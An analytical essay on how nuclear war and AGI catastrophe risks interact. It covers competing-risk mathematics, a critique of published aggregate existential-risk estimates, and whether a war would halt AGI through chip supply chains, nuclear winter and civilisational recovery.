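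The actual probability of an AGI catastrophe is the isolated probability multiplied by the chance that no war happens before AGI arrives. An isolated probability of 20% becomes 19.4%, 17.7% or 14.8% for these three dates. These reductions are probably too large, because Denkenberger and colleagues used 0.6% for full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia in the survey version of their model, and not every such war would stop AI research.

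Forecasts from 2026 cover most of this range. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which the AI must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In April and May, the institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

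| Forecast | 50% date | Years from 2026 | Chance of war first at 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 2034 | 8 | 5% |
| AI researchers, machine intelligence (Portfolio) | 2042 | 16 | 9% |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 | 21 | 12% |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 24 | 13% |
| AI researchers, all occupations (Portfolio) | 2098 | 72 | 35% |

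The last row comes from the same survey as the 2042 date. Respondents asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a 50% date 56 years later than those asked when machines could do every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports a corresponding gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 round. The latest survey's organizers do not know why the gap is so large. For a risk model, the choice between asking about occupations and asking about tasks matters far more than whether respondents assumed that science would continue undisturbed.

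The table also treats each date as certain. If machine intelligence instead has a constant hazard rate with the same median of 16 years, the chance that war comes first rises from 9% to 12%. This is because machine intelligence might then arrive very late, leaving decades in which a war could happen.

The institute's dates are also conditional, because they assume that such AI arrives by 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Their conditional probability was 75% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date somewhere in the late 2050s. The remaining 20% presumably includes futures in which AGI proves too difficult or a war or other disaster stops it. The 80% is therefore unconditional, unlike the AI researchers' date, and a modeller should not reduce it again for nuclear war.

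If AGI arrives early, a war has little time to preclude it, while AGI has more time to preclude a war. Suppose AGI arrives in 20 years and has a 20% chance of immediately ending civilisation. If no other outcome of AGI affects the risk of war, the probability of nuclear war over 100 years falls from 45% to 38%. If AGI always ends the risk of war, by either destroying civilisation or keeping the peace, the probability falls to 11%. Modellers who expect AGI soon can nearly ignore the effect of war on AGI risk, but their estimates of nuclear risk late in the century depend heavily on what they think AGI will do.

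### What first events cannot reveal

Data on first events alone cannot show whether two risks are independent, no matter how much is collected. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. He considered laboratory animals that face several possible causes of death. For each cause, an animal has a potential survival time, the age at which it would die if that were the only danger. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and the corresponding cause.

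Tsiatis assumed that the researchers have so much data that they know the actual probabilities exactly. Let Qᵢ(t) be the chance that an animal survives to age *t* and later dies of cause *i*. For each cause, the researchers can calculate

rᵢ(t) = −Qᵢ′(t) ÷ (Q₁(t) + Q₂(t) + … + Qₖ(t))

The top of the fraction is the rate at which animals die of cause *i* at age *t*, and the bottom is the share of animals still alive. If we assume that the causes are independent and that each rᵢ is the isolated hazard rate of its cause, the resulting model reproduces the data perfectly. This construction works for any set of first events, so some independent model always fits, even when the causes are closely connected. Tsiatis pointed out that researchers often assumed independence and were satisfied when their model matched the observations, although the match was no evidence for the assumption.

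The theorem also shows that Garrabrant's procedure always gives Alice the AGI date from the independent model that fits her beliefs, whether or not those beliefs make the two risks independent. This is because she uses the rate rᵢ(t) for AGI each time she draws again from the futures in which nothing has happened yet. In the great-power rivalry example, the first event is either a war in year 10, with a probability of 60%, or AGI in year 60, with a probability of 40%. The same would be true in a world where AGI is always due in year 60 and an unrelated war has a 60% chance of happening in year 10. But preventing the war would bring AGI in year 20 in most futures of the rivalry world, and never before year 60 in the world with the unrelated war.

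Tsiatis gave an example with two causes in which the chance that the potential survival times exceed t₁ and t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − ct₁t₂). The constant *c* connects the two causes but doesn't affect either isolated probability. With *c* at 0.02, one of the values he used, 37% of animals would survive for ten units of time if only the first cause existed. A researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14%, even with correct arithmetic.

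The probabilities of first events do limit what the isolated probability can be. In the example with hazard rates of 0.6% and 0.4%, an AGI catastrophe comes first in 25.3% of histories over a century, and it would still happen in all of these if there were no nuclear wars. A war comes first in another 37.9%. Without the wars, anything from none to all of those histories might have had an AGI catastrophe later in the century. The isolated probability of an AGI catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from 25.3% to 63.2%, and it is 33.0% if the hazards are independent. The same range applies to forecasts. Even if a panel gave the actual probability of every catastrophe for every year of the century, we couldn't tell from its forecasts how much AGI risk would grow if someone eliminated the risk of nuclear war.

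Medical researchers can partly get around this problem because they can measure differences between their patients. In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), Heckman and Honoré established conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds for two common families of models once such differences are included. That requires many cases to compare, but there is only one human civilisation, and it has not yet had a catastrophe of this kind. Tsiatis thought that a realistic treatment had to come from biology, such as from studying whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia. For nuclear war and AGI, the comparable question is how a war would affect chip factories, power grids and the people who know how to run them.

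## Whether assuming independence understates the total risk

Data on first events cannot show whether two catastrophes are independent, so estimating the total risk requires choosing a rule for combining the individual risks. The usual rule is the independence formula, which multiplies the probabilities of avoiding each catastrophe and subtracts the product from one. The resulting estimate can be too low, correct or too high, depending on the inputs.

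### Catastrophes that exclude each other

In the hundred-year example, the actual probabilities were 37.9% for the war and 25.3% for the AGI catastrophe. Each makes the other impossible, so the total risk is their sum, 63.2%. The independence formula gives 1 − 0.621 × 0.747 = 53.6%, because it subtracts 9.6 percentage points for histories with both catastrophes, which cannot occur. In general, if the actual probabilities are *p* and *q*, the formula gives p + q − pq, which is pq less than the correct total.

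Assuming independence does understate the total risk here, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as the individual risks get smaller. It is 2 percentage points for risks of 10% and 20%, and only 0.02 points for risks of 1% and 2%. For any number of catastrophes that exclude one another, the shortfall is at most half the square of the sum of their probabilities, so for risks that add up to 10% it is at most half a percentage point.

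The isolated probabilities in the same example were 45.1% and 33.0%. The formula gives 1 − 0.549 × 0.670 = 63.2%, which is correct because preclusion prevents only second catastrophes. Adding the isolated probabilities would incorrectly give 78.1%. The formula is exact here only because the timing of the two events is independent.

Neither the independence formula nor addition gives the right total when one input is an isolated probability and the other is an actual one. If nuclear experts supply the isolated 45.1% and AI experts supply the actual 25.3%, for example, the formula gives 59.0% and adding gives 70.4%. The inputs can end up mixed like this if the two groups of experts understood the question differently.

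### A war that delays AGI

The war in that example always ends civilisation. Suppose instead that one nuclear war in ten is an existential catastrophe, and the other nine set industry back so far that nobody builds AGI within the period. Suppose also that the chance of a nuclear war before AGI arrives is 13%, the figure for the expert panel's median date of 2050, and that the isolated risk of an existential catastrophe from AGI is 20%.

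Separate submodels give an existential risk of 1.3% from war and 20% from AGI, which the independence formula combines into 1 − 0.987 × 0.8 = 21.0%. In the shared world, AGI arrives only in the 87% of histories without a war, so it contributes 87% × 20% = 17.4%, and the total is 1.3% + 17.4% = 18.7%. The formula is 2.3 percentage points too high because it includes AGI catastrophes in the 11.7% of histories where civilisation survives a war but does not build AGI in time.

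This error depends on what the total counts and how long a period it covers. If every nuclear war counts as a catastrophe, existential or not, the correct total is 13% + 17.4% = 30.4%, and the formula gives the same figure. If the period is long enough for the survivors to build AGI, with the same 20% risk, the existential total goes back up to 21.0%. If the war left them worse at handling AGI and raised their risk to 40%, the total would be 23.4%, and assuming independence would understate it.

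The formula can also understate the total risk, depending on whether the estimates put into it already account for other catastrophes. If the AI experts had already allowed for war and given the actual 17.4%, the formula would produce 18.5%, slightly below the correct 18.7%.

### Catastrophes that tend to come together

Now suppose that the actual probabilities are 10% for a nuclear war and 20% for an AGI catastrophe, both estimates are correct, and both catastrophes can happen in one history. How often they coincide is still open. The chance of both cannot be greater than the chance of the less likely one, and it cannot be negative. Since the chance of at least one equals p + q minus the chance of both, this limits the total as well:

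max(p, q) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p + q)

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

These are the Fréchet bounds. For risks of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between 20% and 30%, and the chance of both lies between 0% and 10%. The total is lowest if every history with a war also has an AGI catastrophe, and highest if no history has both.

Assuming independence gives a 28% chance of at least one catastrophe and a 2% chance of both. If the inputs are the catastrophes' actual probabilities, the correct total can be at most 2 percentage points above that 28%, but as much as 8 points below it. The formula can therefore overstate the total by much more than it can understate it.

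When a common cause makes both catastrophes more likely, the total risk is lower than independence implies. Suppose great powers are hostile to each other in half of all possible histories. Hostility raises the chance of war from 2% to 18% and the chance of an AGI catastrophe from 10% to 30%, so the averages are still 10% and 20%. Both catastrophes then happen in 2.8% of histories, and at least one happens in 27.2%. Assuming independence would give 2% and 28%. The total is lower because the catastrophes occur together more often, which leaves more histories with neither. But independence understates the chance of both, which matters if a second catastrophe would destroy a civilisation that could have survived the first.

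| Inputs | Connection | Correct total | Independence formula | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual: 37.9% and 25.3% | Each precludes the other | 63.2% | 53.6% | Too low |
| Isolated: 45.1% and 33.0% | Each precludes the other, with independent timing | 63.2% | 63.2% | None |
| Isolated: 1.3% and 20% | War usually delays AGI beyond the period | 18.7% | 21.0% | Too high |
| Actual: 10% and 20% | Hostility makes both more likely | 27.2% | 28.0% | Too high |

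### Ord's total of one in six

Some researchers have published an estimate of the total risk alongside estimates for each cause, and comparing the two might show how they think the risks combine. The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice*, where Toby Ord estimated the chance that each cause would destroy humanity's long-term potential within about a hundred years. Aird (2020) includes most of them in a database of existential risk estimates, and Aird's blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses the rest.

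| Cause | Chance by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
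| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Humanity can lose its long-term potential only once, so if the rows of Ord's table are actual probabilities and each catastrophe has a single cause, they should add up to the total risk. They add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3. The independence formula gives 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's total of 1 in 6. Taken literally, the table looks like a set of isolated probabilities that Ord combined as if they were independent.

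The numbers are too rough to support that conclusion. Ord warned that each could easily be three times higher or lower, which puts the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%. Aird thought even this range suggested too much certainty. If the estimate for AI were 8% instead of 10%, the sum would be 17.0%, which also rounds to 1 in 6. Positive dependence between the causes would also lower the total.

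Overlapping categories would have the same effect. Aird could not tell which kinds of AI catastrophe Ord had in mind. One possibility was AI that destabilises nuclear strategy, and a resulting war could belong in the AI row, the nuclear row or both. Similarly, a forecaster who contributed to Samotsvety (2024), a set of estimates for possible precursors of existential risk, was not sure whether AI-caused wars counted in the AI row. If people count the same event in two rows, the sum of the rows will be larger than the total risk even when the causes don't influence each other.

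The rows also don't show how much the total would fall if a cause disappeared. Aird's database quotes a podcast interview in which Ord guessed that a century without climate change would have 0.1% to 1% less existential risk. Aird takes this to mean percentage points. The climate row is only 0.1%, so if Aird is right, most of the benefit could come from making other catastrophes less likely, for example by easing international tensions.

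### Totals larger than the sum of their parts

Two other sets of estimates have the opposite discrepancy. In July 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimates for human extinction were 5% from nanotechnology weapons, 5% from superintelligent AI, 4% from all wars, 2% from the single biggest engineered pandemic, 0.5% from a nanotechnology accident, 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 0.03% from nuclear terrorism. The median for nuclear wars was 1%, but "all wars" already includes those. The seven separate causes add up to 16.6%, which is less than the 19% median for extinction from any cause.

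The other set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the superforecasters' medians for each cause. They put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.01% from engineered pathogens, 0.0018% from natural pathogens and 0.0043% from other natural causes. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% from AI, 4% from nuclear weapons, 0.8% from engineered pathogens, 1% from natural pathogens and 0.05% from other natural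 causes. The organisers asked for the total risks in separate questions and did not calculate them from the forecasts for each cause.

| Set of estimates | Largest part | Independence total | Sum of parts | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 17.8% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 15.6% | 16.6% | 19% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.47% | 0.47% | 1% |
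| Tournament superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 9.05% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe must lie between the chance from the largest single cause and the sum across all causes, however the causes depend on each other. Ord's total is within this range. The other three totals are above the sums of their parts, so no assumption about dependence can explain them. The superforecasters' 1% is therefore not evidence that interactions double the risk of extinction.

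The obvious explanation is that the lists leave out some causes. Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend their list to be complete, and respondents suggested additions such as totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroid impacts and physics experiments. These could easily account for the missing 2.4 points. The tournament's list omits human-caused climate change and unknown technologies, but it is harder to believe that such causes carry more extinction risk than all the listed ones together.

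Medians also don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose two causes exclude each other and three people estimate the probability of each. The first gives 10% and 1%, the second 1% and 10%, and the third 1% and 1%. Each person's total is the sum of their two estimates, so the totals are 11%, 11% and 2%. The median for each cause is 1%, but the median total is 11%. The medians alone would seem to leave 9 percentage points of risk unexplained, even though each person's estimates are consistent.

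Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that tournament participants with higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. If participants had all ranked in the same order on every risk, and each had added up their own estimates, the median total would have equaled the sum of the medians for each risk. With a weaker correlation, the two figures could differ. The correlation shows that some participants were more pessimistic than others across the board, but it is no evidence that a nuclear war would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

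For catastrophes short of extinction, the total risk can also exceed the sum of the risks from each cause because smaller disasters can combine. If a war kills 6% of humanity and a pandemic kills another 6% three years later, together they pass the threshold of 10% of people dying within five years, but neither does alone. A question about catastrophes from any cause would count this case, while questions about single causes might not. This real interaction between disasters raises the total, but we can't tell from the published medians how much of the gap it explains.

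The experts' figures are even harder to check because different experts estimated each risk. The 30 AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the 13 nuclear experts put the risk of a nuclear one at 8%. Those two figures add up to 20% before counting pandemics. That already equals the median expert's estimate for catastrophes from all causes, perhaps because specialists worry most about their own subject.

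### Which probability the questions asked for

All three sets seem to be estimates of actual probabilities. The Oxford survey asked how likely various disasters were before 2100, and Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from each cause by 2120. The tournament's nuclear question was whether incidents involving nuclear weapons would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by a given date, which only real events can settle.

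On that reading, extinction from one cause excludes extinction from another, so adding the rows is the right way to combine them. The independence formula would give too low a total, by about 1.1 percentage points for Ord's table, 1 point for the Oxford survey and less than 0.0004 points for the superforecasters. For the survey and the superforecasters, the unexplained gap between the sum and the stated total is much larger than this shortfall.

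Forecasters may not have answered the question as worded, however. The tournament's nuclear question did not mention that something else might destroy civilisation first, and a forecaster focused on nuclear winter could easily have ignored this. The rules also let one event count under two causes. They treated nuclear weapons as a cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without them, so a nuclear war started by an AI system would count as a nuclear catastrophe and perhaps as an AI catastrophe too.

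Comparing extinction totals also cannot show whether anyone considered wars that delay AGI. Ord's nuclear row covers only wars that destroy humanity's potential, and most wars that might prevent AGI would appear in no row. The table also doesn't show whether the AI estimate includes any reduction in risk from such wars.

Small changes in wording can move estimates far more than any of these corrections. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that, in a survey of the public described in the full results, extinction estimates given as odds were six orders of magnitude lower than those given as percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among tournament participants. Another blog post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found that respondents to the 2023 survey of AI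 researchers gave a higher probability to human extinction or disempowerment through loss of control over AI than to the same outcome from AI in general, although the second includes the first.

### Newer forecasts

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* tabulated estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus in September 2023. Metaculus defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, as *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains. The estimated chances of one by 2100 were 6.16% for AI, 2.86% for nuclear war, 1.52% for biotechnology, 1.52% for other risks, 0.62% for natural pandemics and almost zero for nanotechnology and climate change.

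The post gives totals of about 17% for catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction if the events are independent, and warns that they probably are not, since one catastrophe could worsen another. Neither total is consistent with the table's estimates. Whether or not the events are independent, the total must lie between the largest single probability and the sum of them all (the Fréchet bounds). The catastrophe estimates add up to only 12.7%, so 17% is too high, and the estimate for near extinction from AI alone is 3.39%, so 1.9% is too low. The independence formula gives 12.2% and 3.65%. The author had updated the table since first publishing it in June 2022 and probably left the old totals in place.

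In the comments, a reader noticed that the separate risks seemed to add up to about 14%, the same as the Metaculus total, and asked whether forecasters saw little risk from unknown causes. One reply was that different people answer each question, so the answers need not be consistent. Another pointed out that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a biological one in 2060 could both happen. The sum would count that history twice and the total only once, so the total could include some risk from other causes even when the two figures match.

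The forecast for the total risk has since risen well above the sum of the estimates for individual catastrophes. In October 2025, the page for jzima's Metaculus question *Human extinction by 2100* (2017) showed a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period by 2100. This is 20 percentage points above the sum of the 2023 estimates, while assuming independence instead of simply adding them changes that sum by only half a point. The dates differ, and Metaculus may have weighted the forecasters differently, but two years of news seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

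Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* also asks how likely it is that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a particular cause. The forecast for AI was 25% in June 2026. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, these probabilities would add up to 100%, but in one snapshot of the series, the probabilities for seven causes added up to 132%. Either some forecasters expect catastrophes with several causes, or the people who answered the different questions disagree.

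The newest set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June. For a world in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

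The survey did not list the other causes, but applying the bounds to these two figures gives a range for their combined risk. If AI catastrophes and all other catastrophes never occur in the same history, the risk from the others is 5%. If the two are independent, it is 5.6%. If every AI catastrophe also counts as a war, a pandemic or some other disaster, it could be as high as 15%. In their written explanations, some experts argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others considered the main non-AI risks substantial in their own right.

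## Whether a nuclear war would stop the development of AGI

The calculations so far have assumed that a nuclear war prevents AGI, at least for the period studied. But survivors might still build AGI years or decades late, once they have replaced the factories they lost. The war might even hardly delay it, if enough chips, trained models and skilled people survive. The war removes the AGI risk for good only if civilisation collapses and never recovers. Which of these happens depends heavily on where the bombs fall, because AI development relies on a few places.

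### What AI development needs, and where it is

A leading AI project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, explains who makes them in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia, Google and a few others design the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside each processor. TSMC then joins the processors and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The factories also need machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them.

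| Input | Who has it | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced processors, all uses | Factories in Taiwan | 62% or 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | United States | 72% |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | China | about 10% |

The 92% and the packaging figure come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chain chokepoints, and the 62% comes from Insurance Journal (2026). The two figures for Taiwan probably differ because "advanced chip" has no agreed definition, and the higher one relies on a 2021 source. Production of AI chips is even more concentrated. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), TSMC makes most of them using a single family of manufacturing processes, and probably only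 two or three plants support it.

The national shares of computing power are from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States had 5,427 data centres of all kinds in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country (Taipei Times, 2026). AI uses far fewer, larger sites. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, 86 sites hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

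After a nuclear war, a country with a working grid could probably still power an AI project with 100,000 chips, though the failure of the national grid would stop it. Each chip draws about one kilowatt, so the project would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, which one medium-sized power station can supply. By comparison, all AI data centres together can draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

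### What the bombs would destroy

*Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) gives the most direct estimate of industrial damage. It uses historical data and fire models to estimate how far the destruction from a warhead of a given size would reach, then overlays the destroyed areas on a map of industrial sites. It also uses seven past disruptions to estimate how much output falls when a given share of industry is out of action.

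Output falls by a much larger percentage than industrial capacity does, because factories depend on one another. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026), a review by one of the study's co-authors, cites an earlier version of the study in which a war between the United States and Russia would destroy about 3% of the world's industrial capacity but cut output by 24%.

The revised study covers two wars. In the first, India and Pakistan each strike the other's cities with 85 warheads of 15 kilotons. India loses about 5% of its industrial output and Pakistan 22%. In the second, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons and is assumed to suffer in proportion. Each country loses about 58% of its industrial output, and the world loses at least 20%. Financial panic, attacks on other NATO members or high-altitude explosions that disable electronics would raise the losses substantially.

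This is a very large war. The largest scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study requested by the US Congress, has 2,000 warheads in total. The study says countries would more likely use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Even in the very large war, about four-fifths of the world's industrial output could survive the explosions. If output normally grows by 2.5% a year, a 20% loss undoes about nine years of growth.

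These are averages for all industry, extrapolated from seven cases, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. A country's largest data centre or only chip factory could survive the loss of half the country's output, or be destroyed when total output barely falls. The study also doesn't estimate how long rebuilding would take.

The main direct loss to AI in a US-Russia war would be American data centres. If all of them were destroyed, the world would keep roughly 28% of its AI computing power. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the total at the end of that year was less than a year old. At that rate of production, Asian factories could replace the American loss in little more than a year if they still had memory, machines, food and customers. Finding customers would be a serious problem because the largest buyers are American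 companies.

China might continue developing AGI by itself, but with much less computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

A war between India and Pakistan would hit none of the main chokepoints. The Iran war is a recent non-nuclear precedent for a regional war that disrupts world trade. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that even a prolonged crisis would probably not derail the expansion of AI computing, though it could slow the building of data centres.

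### A war over Taiwan

A conventional war between China and Taiwan could set AI back further than a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates of the damage. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, the world's production of microprocessors would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years. The post describes its analysis as mostly speculation and calls for proper modelling.

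The longer estimate depends on how hard it would be to replace TSMC's know-how. Much of the company's lead comes from its engineers' experience in getting a high share of working chips from each wafer, and new factories elsewhere would have to learn this again, possibly without those engineers. Factories in other countries also use Taiwanese materials. But Samsung and Intel already make advanced processors, Nvidia has used Samsung in the past, and TSMC has a plant in Arizona, all of which supports a shorter estimate.

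Governments could also redirect processor production from phones and other products to AI. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025. If Taiwan makes 62% of advanced processors, the rest of the world makes 38%, about three times as much as AI uses. If Taiwan makes 92%, the remaining 8% is two-thirds of what AI uses. Either way, AI could continue at some scale if it received the production outside Taiwan.

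Packaging and memory are harder to replace, because the same four companies already used more than 90% of the supply of both. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new capacity takes years to build. A delay of several years therefore seems more likely than one of 20 months or 15 years, but this is a judgement, and nobody has tested how fast the industry could adapt.

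If such a war led to a nuclear exchange between the United States and China, it would threaten about 82% of the world's AI computing power as well as the Taiwanese factories. This is the nuclear war that would do the most direct damage to AI development, but none of the damage studies above covers it, and the earlier hazard rate of 0.6% a year leaves out wars involving China.

A conventional war over Taiwan may also be much more likely than a US-Russia nuclear war. The post quotes a prediction market that gave a 37% chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030, compared with about a 3% chance of a US-Russia nuclear war over five years, at 0.6% a year. The market also gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, which the post's author thought was perhaps a bit high. The post criticises AI forecasters for rarely saying whether they have allowed for such a war. A model that includes nuclear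 war but not conventional war may therefore miss the more likely cause of delay.

### Hunger in countries that nobody bombed

A US-Russia war might stop East Asia's chip makers without hitting them, if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests around the world. In the best-known study of this, Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and cooled the climate by between 1 and 16 °C (Scientific American, *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*). They then used models of crops and fisheries to calculate how many calories each country would have left. In the worst case, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, more than five billion people would die of hunger, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*.

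The results depend strongly on the amount of soot. In the second year after a war that produced 47 million tonnes, the world could still supply about 2,380 kilocalories per person per day if everyone shared equally, ate the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home. With 150 million tonnes, the figure is 1,080, less than an average body uses at rest. In a later study of maize, reported by PreventionWeb, the world's harvest fell by 7% with 5.5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with 165 million.

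The main dispute is over how much soot a war would produce. Soot cools the climate for years only if firestorms carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Alan Robock's group at Rutgers, which includes Xia, expects a lot of soot to get there, while researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory expect little. Their results differ by a factor of about 70 when adjusted to the same explosive yield. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), written with help from ALLFED's staff, reports that estimates range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed", largely because nobody knows how well modern cities burn.

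Critics say the Rutgers group's assumptions are too pessimistic, and other researchers cannot easily check the Los Alamos results because the data and code are hard to get. Jehn's review adds that many of the later studies of food and oceans use the same climate simulations. The studies' agreement on severe effects is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. The crop models have also never been calibrated for such dim light.

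The National Academies did not settle the dispute. Their committee ran no models of its own and did not consider radioactive fallout. It found that the fires and people's reactions were the largest sources of uncertainty, and recommended that several teams simulate the same wars and compare results. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) also describes scientists as divided. Newer simulations from the University of Exeter support the view that even a regional war would disturb the world's climate for years.

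How many people starve depends on trade and adaptation as well as harvests. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops and that people adapt only a little. Jehn's review describes a study that assumes continued trade and rapid adaptation, and concludes that many of the famine deaths, perhaps even all, would be preventable. But *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that a severe loss of sunlight would cut food imports by 50% to 100% in many countries.

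Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all import much of their food. In a severe nuclear winter with little trade, their governments would have to feed people before they could turn to making chips. Sea ice might also close some important ports. Chip making depends on trade too, since Dutch machines and Korean memory have to reach Taiwan. Whether a US-Russia war delays AGI by two years or by thirty probably depends more on soot and trade than on the number of factories hit.

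### Whether civilisation would recover

A war would prevent AGI permanently only if every surviving society remained unable to build it. Few people have estimated the chance of this directly, but some figures from earlier sections imply rough limits on it.

Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war includes a collapse without recovery. If the chance of a US-Russia war over the century is 45%, that implies only about one such war in 450 would be an existential catastrophe. If Ord thought war was ten times less likely, the share would be about one in 45. The average long-term losses in the two versions of the foods model, 42% and 7%, point to much higher numbers. A permanent collapse would remove most of the future's value, so its probability could not be much above these losses. It could be far below them, because they also include other harms, such as worse values after the war.

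The range from 0.2% to 42% shows how little anyone knows, and no past event can narrow it much. *End time economics* notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their former populations in about ten years, and Japan and Germany rebuilt quickly after 1945. But these cities and countries had outside help. The Hiroshima bomb was also close in size to the 15-kiloton warheads in Blouin and colleagues' India-Pakistan scenario, and the warheads in their scenario of an attack on the United States are roughly 7 to 50 times as powerful as those.

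Several things would make recovery more likely. Survivors would be spread over many regions with different problems, so one failure would not affect them all. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, Australia's output of major crops and sea fish in the second year is 24% higher than normal. Books, tools and machines would remain, and survivors could reuse metal from ruins instead of mining and smelting ore. They would also know that electricity, vaccines and computers are possible, which the first inventors did not.

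In their paper on the loss of industry, Denkenberger and colleagues list reasons why recovery might fail. People have already used up the most accessible fuels and minerals, the future climate may be less stable than that of the past 10,000 years, and technical knowledge might be permanently lost. A prolonged collapse would also leave humanity exposed to supervolcanoes and asteroids.

These obstacles seem more likely to delay AGI for a long time than to prevent it permanently. Without easily mined coal, a new industrial revolution would be slower and would have to rely more on wood, water power and scrap. But the obstacles would prevent AGI permanently only if they kept every society from building it for as long as people exist. A chance of a few per cent that this would happen after a full-scale US-Russia war seems reasonable, but no measurement supports that estimate.

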